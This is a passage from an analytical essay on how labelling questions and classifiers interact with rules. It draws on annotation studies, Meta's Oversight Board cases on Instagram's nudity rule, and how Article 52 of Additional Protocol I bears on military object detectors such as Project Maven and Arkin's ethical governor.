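Their results support a narrower claim, that one way of dividing the task gives answers that differ from people's. Suppose the normative group only wanted stronger evidence before saying yes. The managers could then keep the descriptive labels and raise their threshold from 50% to, say, 75%, which would allow the shaggy dog. The task would still consist of facts and a rule, with a stricter standard of proof in between. Raising the threshold would fail if some dogs with a descriptive score of 60% had a normative score of 55% and others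 10%, for reasons that the three features did not capture. The researchers report that normative scores often fell outside the range they expected from the descriptive ones, but they calculated that range by assuming the two scores should be equal, so a uniform shift towards leniency would also produce many such cases. Someone could settle the question by fitting a curve that predicts the normative score from the descriptive one and checking how much variation was left.

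A more basic reply is that the fact-first answer might be the better one. If the building's owners banned large dogs, a labeller who agrees that a dog is large but hesitates to turn it away has softened the rule without authority. Schauer's argument for holding the park keeper to the words of the rule applies here too. Similarly, online platforms generally write policies for front-line moderators to leave as little as possible to personal judgment, according to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content. For business decisions, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend scoring each relevant factor separately before anyone decides, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Kahneman said in an interview reported by the NZ Herald that one purpose is "to delay intuition".

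Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which order is correct. They point out that many respected institutions judge first and explain later. Juries usually announce a verdict without reporting the facts they found, and the justices of the US Supreme Court vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. American courts have long refused to make criminal jurors confirm each element of an offence before reaching a verdict, because they presume that a plain "guilty" or "not guilty" protects defendants better. The direction of the gap in the labelling experiment fits this presumption. But Sood (2023) writes in *Reaching a Verdict* that nobody had examined the presumption empirically before her, and she calls it "crumbling" in her subtitle.

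Asking about parts can also help or hurt, depending on how the task is divided. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had language models decide how well a reference text supported an answer. Splitting the answer into separate claims made them less accurate than an overall judgment on two datasets where completeness mattered. On one of these, splitting the reference text instead made them 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate. On a small set of items with a looser standard of support, splitting the answer did slightly better. The better procedure for the pet rule likewise depends on what the owners want the rule to do. They should ask about size if they want every large dog out, but if they want the decisions a reasonable neighbour would make, they should ask the neighbours about violations and accept that some large dogs will stay.

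### Personal opinions and written guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, draw a different distinction with confusingly similar names. In their "descriptive" approach, labellers give their own opinions, as in a survey. In their "prescriptive" approach, labellers put their opinions aside and apply one view set out in the dataset creators' guidelines. Röttger and colleagues think each approach suits some purposes, but warn against collecting labels without choosing between them.

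Sixty people were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa, the agreement score described earlier, to more than two people.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
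| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third row is the most useful for anyone who writes rules. Telling people to apply criteria and giving them a one- or two-sentence definition produced no more agreement than asking for their feelings. Hart would have expected a short definition in general words to leave much doubt. The detailed guidelines removed most of the doubt by deciding doubtful cases beforehand. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people followed the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines drew the line in the right place. Röttger and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreements to mistakes in applying the guidelines or to guidelines that need more work.

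Balagopalan and colleagues regard both approaches as descriptive in their own sense, because both ask about a feature of the post and neither asks whether it breaks a platform's policy. This seems slightly unfair to the prescriptive group, who applied written criteria much as a moderator would and lacked only a statement that a post meeting the criteria broke a rule. But that statement may matter, based on Balagopalan and colleagues' evidence. A platform could write excellent guidelines, get nearly perfect agreement on what counts as hate speech, and still train a classifier that removes more posts than the same people would have. Neither experiment varied both the guidelines and the question, so how the two effects combine is unknown.

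Researchers use the prescriptive approach on real policies. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under a scheme based on Twitter's hateful conduct policy. Three native speakers judged each tweet. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item. The owner of a rule could then see whether two annotators disagreed about a tweet or about which part of the rule covered it.

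### Language models as labellers

Smaller changes than these can alter people's labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 917 people one of five screen layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. People labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech before offensive language. But classifiers trained on labels from one layout did no better on test labels from that layout than on test labels from the others. Balagopalan and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage when training and testing used the same question. One likely reason for the difference is that people are still deciding the same thing when the layout changes, but not when the question changes to one about a violation.

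Researchers increasingly give this work to language models. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, with the same definitions throughout. The share labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Six of the seven models were largely consistent when they repeated the same task, so repeating a single design with one of them would have given little sign that the results depended on the design. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose kappa across repeated runs fell as low as 0.19 under some designs. The same design change could also affect people and models in opposite ways. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by almost 3.

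Models respond to the content of a rule as well as its presentation. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave three models competing scholarly definitions of six contested terms, including "terrorism" and "protest". Published definitions of protest, for example, differ on whether labour strikes count. Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the model and the term, while rewording a definition without changing its meaning changed 1.4% to 22.2%. The 61.0% is misleading because it comes from one-sentence claims that lacked the facts some definitions of "fake news" require. Still, for every model and term, switching definitions changed more labels than rewording did.

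Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, come closer to a normative label because they asked models whether someone had broken a rule. Their scenarios included shoes in an apartment, dogs in a restaurant and vehicles in a park. In the first study, four models and 115 people all gave weight to both the text and the purpose of the rule. They also did so in new scenarios that the models could not have seen in training, though both people and models relied somewhat less on the text there. But the models' answers varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match, so 20 answers from one model are a poor substitute for 20 people when measuring how much people disagree.

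None of these three studies had the same models answer both the descriptive and the normative question, so they do not show whether models become more lenient when a rule is at stake. Some evidence suggests that models can be stricter than people even when given the rule. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the paper's authors and a model judged whether software agents had broken written policies. The people disagreed on one of 208 cases and found violations in 20% of the rest. The model found violations in 77%, and about three quarters of those it reported were false alarms. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models judged whether responses fitted a country's documented norms. When they disagreed with people, the models were stricter about 86% of the time.

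Other models err towards leniency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, three of the four models used as judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed about twenty violations for every false alarm under one set of instructions, and about five for every false alarm after the researchers added a few examples to the prompt. A building manager who replaced human labellers with a model could therefore ban more dogs or fewer, and would have to compare the model with people on the pet rule itself to find out which.

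## The nudity rule on Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had to disclose more than most companies about how its classifiers enforce a rule. Users who lose an appeal inside the company can take their case to its Oversight Board. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and Meta responds publicly to each of its recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Two of the Board's cases concern the rule against nudity on Instagram.

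### A post for Pink October

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture made up of eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". The user explained in a Portuguese title that the picture was meant to raise awareness of the disease. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, decided in January 2021, a classifier trained to identify nudity in photographs detected the post and removed it without human involvement.

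The written rule allowed the post. Facebook, as Meta was then called, applied one standard on nudity to both platforms. It banned pictures of nude adults and counted "uncovered female nipples" as nudity except in certain contexts, with "breast cancer awareness" among the examples. In simplified form,

violation = N and not E,

where N means that the picture shows an uncovered female nipple and E means that the context is one of the exceptions. A detector that looks only for N will usually be right, because most pictures with N have no such context. This post had both.

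Instagram also had its own shorter guidelines, which named exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but not for breast cancer awareness. The removal notice quoted these guidelines, so the user read a version of the rule that seemed to forbid the post.

The user appealed, but the Oversight Board could not establish that a person had reviewed the appeal. Facebook had said that the pandemic had reduced its capacity and that people would not review every appeal. It discovered the mistake and restored the post only after the Board took the case in December, when the October campaign was over. For about two months, the learned category had in effect been the rule for this user. Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case because no one disagreed any longer, and argued that it was irrelevant whether a person or a program had removed the post. The Board rejected the request and observed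 that when removal is fully automated, the policies are "essentially embedded into code".

### Why the classifier missed the exception

The Board blamed the error on a failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published in February 2021, gives a different explanation. Meta's systems did consider text in pictures, but people who post forbidden nudity sometimes add "breast cancer" to evade detection, so Meta could not exempt everything with those words. The systems learned from examples that reviewers had confirmed as violations or non-violations, and there were fewer examples of breast cancer posts because they were very rare compared with violating nudity.

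Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right, but Meta's is more troubling because it would mean that the classifier missed this exception even though it had learned from normative labels. Such labels do not help much if the cases that matter rarely come up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 pictures show uncovered female nipples and that 200 of them are awareness posts. If all the others break the rule, a program that removes every picture is right 99.8% of the time, so training does little to correct it, as with the age limit in Bench-Capon's networks. If the program cannot tell the 200 posts from the rest and its scores are calibrated, it gives every picture a 0.998 probability of breaking the rule, and so is almost certain each time it wrongly removes an awareness post.

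Meta also said that it typically launches automated removal only when the automation is at least as accurate as human reviewers. Reviewers who judged 97% of these pictures correctly, including 180 of the 200 awareness posts, would be less accurate overall than the program that removes all 200.

The Board recommended better detection of text on pictures and an internal audit of a representative sample of automated removals. It wanted users to know when a program had removed their post and to be able to appeal to a person. It also asked Meta to publish how many automated removals people later reversed.

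Meta added breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines, and in July 2021 it deployed better methods for recognising breast cancer context from text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* says these methods helped it send 2,500 more posts to human review, instead of removing them automatically, in 30 days of February and March 2023. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) gives another figure from Meta, 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April 2023, and mentions a new classifier for health content. Meta did not say how many of these posts the reviewers allowed, or how many awareness posts its systems still removed without review.

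The change still seems well designed. Posts with signs of a health context now go to a human reviewer instead of getting an automatic exemption, so someone who writes "breast cancer" on pornography gains little. They go to review even when the nudity classifier is confident and its score alone would have led to removal.

### Who counts as "female"

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerns two posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. In the first picture, from 2021, both are bare-chested with tape over their nipples. In the second, from 2022, one is clothed and the other covers their nipples with their hands. In the captions, the couple discuss transgender healthcare and ask for donations towards surgery to give one of them a flatter chest.

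Human reviewers removed both posts, under a rule against sexual solicitation. In public, Meta defined implicit solicitation as an indirect offer of or request for sex, combined with something sexually suggestive. Its internal guidance was much broader. A link to another profile or a subscription website could count as the offer, and "female breasts" covered by hands or objects counted as a suggestive pose. A reviewer who followed the guidance literally could therefore treat a fundraising link and some tape as an offer of sex. Meta admitted that reviewers sometimes made this kind of mistake, for example when a model tagged her photographer. (Fuller would have asked what the rule was for.)

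Meta restored the posts after the Oversight Board selected the case, and the Board agreed that they broke no rule. The pictures clearly complied with the nudity rule because the nipples were covered. A classifier that reliably recognised tape and hands would have had no reason to flag them for visible nipples. On solicitation, the Board reasoned partly that the breasts belonged to people who do not identify as women. Someone who uses "female" for a type of body would reject that part of the reasoning, even after seeing the same pictures and captions. The Board also found the pictures not sexually suggestive, so its decision did not depend only on the meaning of "female".

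The nudity rule itself depends much more on the word. Meta told the Board that it would have allowed these pictures even with the nipples uncovered, because the captions and hashtags made the transgender or non-binary context explicit. A cisgender woman who posted an identical picture of herself would break the rule. A program that receives only the photograph has to classify both posts the same way, however well it recognizes what the photograph shows.

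A program that also read the captions could follow Meta's guidance, but it could not show that Meta's interpretation of "female" is correct. Many people told the Board that they did not know whether Meta went by gender identity, sex assigned at birth or appearance. The guidance used all three in different places. People who said they were non-binary could show their nipples whatever the size or shape of their breasts. Transgender women who had had breast augmentation could not show theirs unless there was scarring over the nipple. When the context was unclear and the person "presents as female", reviewers were told to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule, which decided doubtful cases without defining the word.

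The Board's members could all see what the photographs showed, but they disagreed about what should replace the nudity rule. Some wanted a rule that made no distinction by sex or gender. Others accepted that in principle but doubted that Meta could then protect people from having intimate pictures shared without their consent. A third group thought that human rights law permits such distinctions when they are reasonable and serve a legitimate aim, and that a neutral rule might cause other harms.

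The table applies Meta's guidance, as the Board described it in 2023, to four invented posts. All of them show uncovered nipples.

| Post | Result under the guidance | What better recognition could do |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer symptoms, explained in Portuguese | allowed | read the text and identify the exception |
| Pornography with "breast cancer" written on it | removed | find signs that the health context is false |
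| Person whose caption says they are non-binary | allowed | read the caption, but not settle who counts as "female" |
| The same photograph with no caption or other context, if the person looks female to the reviewer | removed | describe the body in more detail, but not discover the person's identity |

In the first row, the classifier's owner and its critics agree on the right answer, so more training examples and a better program can reduce the errors. In the last two rows, Meta could train a program to reproduce its guidance almost perfectly, but people who reject the guidance would still call the results wrong.

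### How a post reaches a reviewer

Human review can help with both problems, since a reviewer can notice an exception or refer a disputed question to the people responsible for the rule. But a reviewer sees a post only if a person or a system refers it. Meta distinguishes systems that flag posts for human review from systems that remove posts automatically. If a post's score is high enough for automatic removal, the classifier does not abstain, and users cannot report the post once it is gone, so it can reach a reviewer only through an appeal or an audit.

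In Brazil, the appeal did not correct the mistake. Even a perfect appeals process would miss users who give up, or who believe a removal notice that leaves out the exception. The audit the Board recommended doesn't depend on users, but a representative sample is a slow way to find a rare exception. If 100,000 removals included 200 awareness posts, an auditor who checked 1,000 removals at random would find two on average, and would have about a 13% chance of finding none (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). Meta could find them faster by also sampling removed posts that mention cancer, surgery or protest, the contexts in which its rule makes exceptions.

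The couple's posts had the opposite problem, because reviewers saw them repeatedly. Meta's systems first classified the 2021 picture as unlikely to break the rules. Reviewers left it up after three users reported it, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth report. The systems sent the 2022 picture to reviewers three times, and the third reviewer removed it. At least two of those referrals came from the nudity classifier, although the picture was outside the nudity rule.

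Each review was another chance to remove the post by mistake, because a decision to keep it did not prevent the next review and a single decision to remove it took it down. If every reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly removing a post, the chance that at least one of four reviewers will do so is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The couple appealed both removals, and human reviewers upheld both. Meta could not explain to the Oversight Board why its reviewers had found solicitation, or say which rules each of its automated systems had been enforcing. To reduce the risk of mistaken removals, Meta could require stronger grounds for removing an unchanged post that several reviewers have already cleared.

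Reviewers may also see too little of a post, and one who is shown only an image of a bare chest may have no more context than the classifier had. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table from August 2026, includes a request that moderators be able to see the whole post when the system sends them only one of its images. Meta replied in November 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and the table still lists the work as in progress.

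### The rule in 2025 and 2026

In October and November 2024, four years after the Brazilian post, Meta wrongly removed 15 more breast cancer posts by users in 11 countries. Six contained drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four contained photographs with people's accounts of their own illness. Meta acknowledges in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that it restored all 15 only after the Board drew its attention to them.

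These posts reached the Oversight Board because the people who posted them kept appealing, so they do not show how common the mistake is. The Board did not report whether programs or people had made the original decisions, but it thought that human review of appeals might have caught such clear cases. It wrote that Meta had declined its recommendation on appeals, saying that people already review most appeals when capacity allows, and had never properly addressed the audit. Meta, however, lists the recommendation on appeals as fully implemented.

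The rule has become more detailed, but it still uses the disputed word "female". In the October 2026 text of Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, the ban covers "visible female nipples" except in breastfeeding or protest. Meta also allows them in a medical or health context with a warning label, and in the context of gender confirmation surgery with a label and for adults only. A classifier must therefore identify which exception applies. Meta says it has partly implemented the Board's 2023 request for criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender, and it considers its work on the request complete.

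Ordinary reviewers cannot apply some exceptions. Meta has an unpublished exception for bare-chested Indigenous women in some circumstances. The Board asked Meta to publish it but to apply it "on escalation only", where the picture reflects accepted custom and does not misrepresent it. Ordinary reviewers therefore do not have to make a difficult cultural judgment in seconds. But if a classifier confidently removes a woman's picture, the exception helps her only if somebody escalates her case.

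Meta has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. These may well be better at reading a Portuguese title, but the published figures do not show how they treat exceptions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter, which would allow up to 200 million mistakes in 200 billion items. Most of those items do not come close to breaking any rule, so the percentage would be tiny even if Meta removed every breast cancer post. A more relevant but older figure is that Meta reversed 21% of the nudity removals that Instagram users appealed between April and June 2022, though people probably appeal more often when they have a good case.

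In the same 2026 report, the estimated prevalence of forbidden nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labelled the sample. Meta plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence in later reports. If those tools and the enforcement systems both fail to apply the same exception, the reports will count the wrongly removed posts as violations.

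## Civilian objects and military objectives in the law of war

Meta can rewrite its nudity rule, but armies have to apply the definition of a military objective that a diplomatic conference adopted in 1977, in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, they may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Some armies now run detectors on drone and satellite images, and the detectors return labels such as "truck" and "building". Before an attack, someone has to decide whether the labeled object is a military objective or a civilian object.

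### The two tests in Article 52

An object is a military objective only if it passes two tests at the same time. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and advises states on it. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists tanks, warships and military radars among the objects that contribute to military action by their nature. It also mentions a hill, which may contribute by its location; a hotel where troops are staying, which may contribute by its use; and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, which contributes by its purpose. Purpose here means what the enemy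 intends to do with the object, so an attacker who relies on purpose needs evidence of the enemy's intentions.

The test of military advantage depends on the attacker's situation as well as on the object. Blowing up a bridge may stop an advance on Monday and achieve nothing on Friday, when the front has moved 200 km away. "Definite" excludes an advantage that is only hypothetical. With x for the object and h for the hour, the definition is

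M(x, h) = C(x, h) and A(x, h),

where M means "is a military objective", C means "makes an effective contribution to military action" in one of the four ways, and A means "attacking it offers a definite military advantage". Passing both tests does not make an attack lawful by itself. The attacker must also take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. (Hospitals, schools and cultural property have further rules of their own.)

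### A class with no appearance of its own

Paragraph 1, as reprinted in *Additional Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949)* (2022), defines civilian objects by exclusion, as "all objects which are not military objectives". In the notation above, x is a civilian object at hour h whenever M(x, h) is false. The class includes teapots, olive presses, cathedrals and chicken coops, which share no feature that a camera could record.

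The marketplace's label "not a weapon" was also a leftover category, but people could recognise most weapons by sight. Military objectives are harder to recognise because they include hills and hotels. Nobody can collect typical pictures of civilian objects to train a classifier, because almost any picture would qualify, including many pictures of things that armies lawfully attack.

The definition depends on time, which causes a further problem. Suppose a bus carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and it looks the same in a satellite picture from each trip. A classifier that receives only the pictures must be wrong about one of them.

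In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) finds the Protocol's order of verification illogical. The Protocol tells attackers to verify first that a target is not civilian and only then that it is a military objective, but they can establish that something is a civilian object only by finding that it fails the tests for a military objective.

### Doubt, and the states outside the treaty

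Under paragraph 3, if there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or a school, is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Lawyers disagree about how far this presumption extends. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, read it narrowly in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They note that the presumption concerns only use, so it does not apply when the doubt is about location or purpose. They also exclude means of transport, installations and communication facilities, arguing that people do not ordinarily dedicate these solely to civilian purposes. On this reading, the presumption covers a family's house but not the truck parked beside it. The ICRC describes the presumption more broadly, as covering civilian objects that might have become military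 objectives by use, purpose or location. The rule term "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" therefore has its own penumbra of unclear cases. The United Kingdom, which is a party to the treaty, has limited the presumption to cases of "substantial doubt".

About 175 states have ratified the Protocol. According to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The two-part definition probably binds them anyway, because the ICRC and many governments regard it as customary law, which is based on what states generally do and accept as obligatory. But Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether the presumption is also customary law. They note that the ICRC's study of customary law discusses the presumption in its commentary but does not make it a rule.

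Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that such a presumption existed. It warned that a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows and would encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The July 2023 revision recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's general counsel, announced the revision in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, published by Just Security.

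The duty leaves commanders some discretion. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that the revised text sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Commanders who act in good faith and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt". What is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians if the commander is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected advantage. Nasu and Watts nevertheless find the American presumption too broad, since it applies before any doubt has arisen. In another post in that series, *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, a military lawyer objects that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers now have to advise commanders to presume civilian status without being able to tell them how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

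### Power grids, oil tankers and data

Many objects serve soldiers and civilians at once. The Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets* explains that transport, communication and energy systems have no special category, so attackers must apply the ordinary test to the facts at the time. If a substation powers both an air-defence radar and a town's waterworks, most lawyers would call it a military objective as long as attacking it offers a definite advantage. The loss of water then counts as civilian harm. Lawyers disagree more about how closely the power supply must be tied to military action.

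In 2005, the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission held by a majority that Eritrea's new Hirgigo power station, which Ethiopian aircraft had bombed in 2000, was a military objective. The commission's president, Hans van Houtte, dissented. Judges can sometimes avoid deciding whether a target was a military objective. When the International Criminal Court issued warrants in 2024 for four senior Russian figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes hit civilian objects. They added that even if some of the installations were military objectives, the expected harm to civilians would still have been clearly excessive.

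The second dispute is over objects that help sustain a war but are not used in the fighting. The US manual counts an object as contributing to military action if it supports the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, and American lawyers cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton, which paid for weapons. On this view, US aircraft could lawfully bomb tanker trucks carrying oil that Islamic State meant to sell. The ICRC and most scholars outside the United States reject this view because they consider money too remote from military action and think nearly any profitable business would become a target. A commenter on Just Security's *Law of War Manual* page, writing in a year when the United States was fighting Iran, likewise insists that economically important infrastructure is not a lawful target unless attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

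Both sides would call the same tanker truck a military objective if it were taking fuel to a tank regiment. They would disagree if it were taking the fuel to a market to raise money for the regiment, even though nobody disputes what the truck is or where it is going.

It is unclear whether computer data counts as an "object". The drafters of 1977 were thinking of things one can see and touch. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an object, so deleting a country's civil records would not by itself be an attack on a civilian object. Denmark and Israel have taken broadly the same view. A minority of the manual's experts would protect at least some essential civilian data. Norway treats data as an object, France extends protection to civilian content such as bank and medical records,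 and the Red Cross's lawyers argue that replacing paper files with digital ones should not leave people with less protection. This is an example of what Waismann called open texture, because the established use of "object" in 1977 did not settle whether the word covered a database that a foreign army could erase from another continent.

### What overhead detectors can label

In 2018, the Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released xView, one of the best-known public collections of satellite pictures. It contains about a million marked objects under 60 labels, in pictures where each pixel covers 30 cm of ground (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, *xView: Objects in Context in Overhead Imagery*, 2018). Xia, Bai and colleagues introduced DOTA the same year in *DOTA: A Large-scale Dataset for Object Detection in Aerial Images*. It began with 15 labels and now has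 18, including "plane", "harbor", "small vehicle" and "large vehicle".

Neither collection has a label for military objectives, civilian objects or even armoured vehicles. The only tanks in either are for storing or carrying things such as oil. Researchers also use the datasets for mapping and disaster relief, so these omissions are not a flaw. Militaries have their own unpublished label sets, which presumably include battle tanks, but the public ones are enough to show how a detector's output relates to the two tests.

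| Situation | Closest xView label | Closest DOTA label | Under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck taking olives to a press | cargo truck | large vehicle | civilian object |
| The same truck taking soldiers to the front | cargo truck | large vehicle | military objective by use, if destroying it offers a definite advantage |
| The same truck with olives again the next day | cargo truck | large vehicle | civilian object |
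| Bridge that a tank column is about to cross | none | bridge | military objective by purpose, if destroying it would hold up the column |
| The same bridge after the front has moved away | none | bridge | civilian object, unless it still serves the enemy in some other way |
| Bridge carrying army supplies and a town's commuters | none | bridge | military objective if it passes both tests, with the harm to the town still to be weighed |

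The labels stay the same across the first three rows and across the last three. xView has separate labels for cargo trucks, utility trucks and pickups, but these finer divisions do not help because an army can requisition any of them. A DOTA detector would find the bridge and an xView detector would not, because only the DOTA team chose to label bridges.

An army could have people label pictures "military objective" or "civilian object". The labellers would need to know how each object was being used when the picture was taken and what military advantage destroying it would have brought. Even with perfect labels, a program given only the pictures would have to rely on proxies such as canvas covers or dirt roads, which also appear in pictures of farmers' trucks.

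Better input would help a system judge use and purpose. Video might show soldiers climbing into the truck, which is good evidence of its use, and intercepted orders might provide evidence of purpose. Military advantage is harder to judge because it depends partly on the attacker's own plans. If the attacker intends to cross the bridge tomorrow, destroying it today may be a disadvantage, and a picture of the bridge would not show that.

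### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished a day's work as farm labourers at an olive press and bought coffee on the road. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

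*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published in November, reports that a Project Maven detector found the vehicle, which people had missed while most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. The ground commander then called in the attack. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, trained computer vision models on large amounts of drone and satellite footage and, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on it, introduced them in Iraq and Syria in December 2017.

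The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. The public evidence does not establish who the men were or what else the commander knew about a vehicle moving at night close to a raid.

It does show what the detector contributed. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons:

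- noticing through a sensor that something is there
- confirming that it is the particular target someone has already chosen
- matching it to a stored profile
- building such a profile before the mission
- classifying it in law as a military objective

According to Shabibi, Maven identified a vehicle in the sense of detecting it or matching it to a profile. The strike required identification in the legal sense, which depended on what the vehicle was being used for and whether the men in it were fighters or civilians taking part in the fighting.

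If Barakat's account is true, the strike hit a civilian object and the people in it. The detector's label, "vehicle", was correct whether or not the military was right to reject his claim, and an engineer checking the output would have marked it correct. A more accurate detector would not have changed what the commander needed to find out. But without the detection, perhaps nobody would have considered the vehicle at all. A detector that finds more vehicles gives commanders more legal questions to answer, often in the same amount of time.

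Maven was a decision-support system, meaning it informed a person who then ordered the attack. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun compared such systems with autonomous weapons for SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, and found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions. Shabibi argues that Maven's introduction in Somalia coincided with more civilian harm and that there is no evidence it reduced harm. However, the number of American strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any increase it caused.

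### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build the legal check into the weapon. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), which he wrote with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, describes how to do this. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which closes a valve when the engine runs too fast.

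The rest of the robot's software proposes a strike. The governor converts what the robot's sensors and mission files report into logical statements, and compares these with a stored list of constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions drawn from the law of war. Others are obligations, drawn from the orders for the mission, that call for force against certain targets. In simplified form,

permission = not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ),

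where each F is true if the strike would break one of the prohibitions and each O is true if one of the obligations calls for it. A single broken prohibition is enough to stop the strike, and so is the absence of any order that requires it. If the strike passes, the governor searches for a choice of weapon and aiming point that keeps the expected harm to civilians within bounds, and withholds fire if it finds none.

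One of the prohibitions must amount to "the target is not a military objective". The formula can use that statement only if it is true or false, so it can't handle "probably" or "yes, if selling oil counts as military action". As with the British Nationality Act program and Silverman's park program, a person has to settle the doubtful term first. Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation, including a case where a drone finds fighters gathered in a cemetery and must hold its fire. The simulation supplied the facts about who the people were and where they stood, so it was a useful test of the easier part of the task, which is applying the rules correctly to those facts.

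Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, made this a central objection in papers such as *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He pointed out that the governor depended on information from systems that nobody had yet built, and he thought that sensors could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. He argued that even with perfect sensors, a programmer would have no definition to encode, because the Protocol defines civilians negatively and leaves the rest to common sense and an understanding of the situation. Sharkey was mostly concerned with people, but his argument applies equally to civilian objects, which Article 52 defines in the same way.

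Arkin replied that soldiers also make these mistakes, and sometimes do wrong on purpose. He cited a 2006 US Army survey from Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it can wait to be shot at before firing. Arkin thought robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers in certain narrow kinds of mission, and that this would save civilian lives, though he did not promise that robots would never err.

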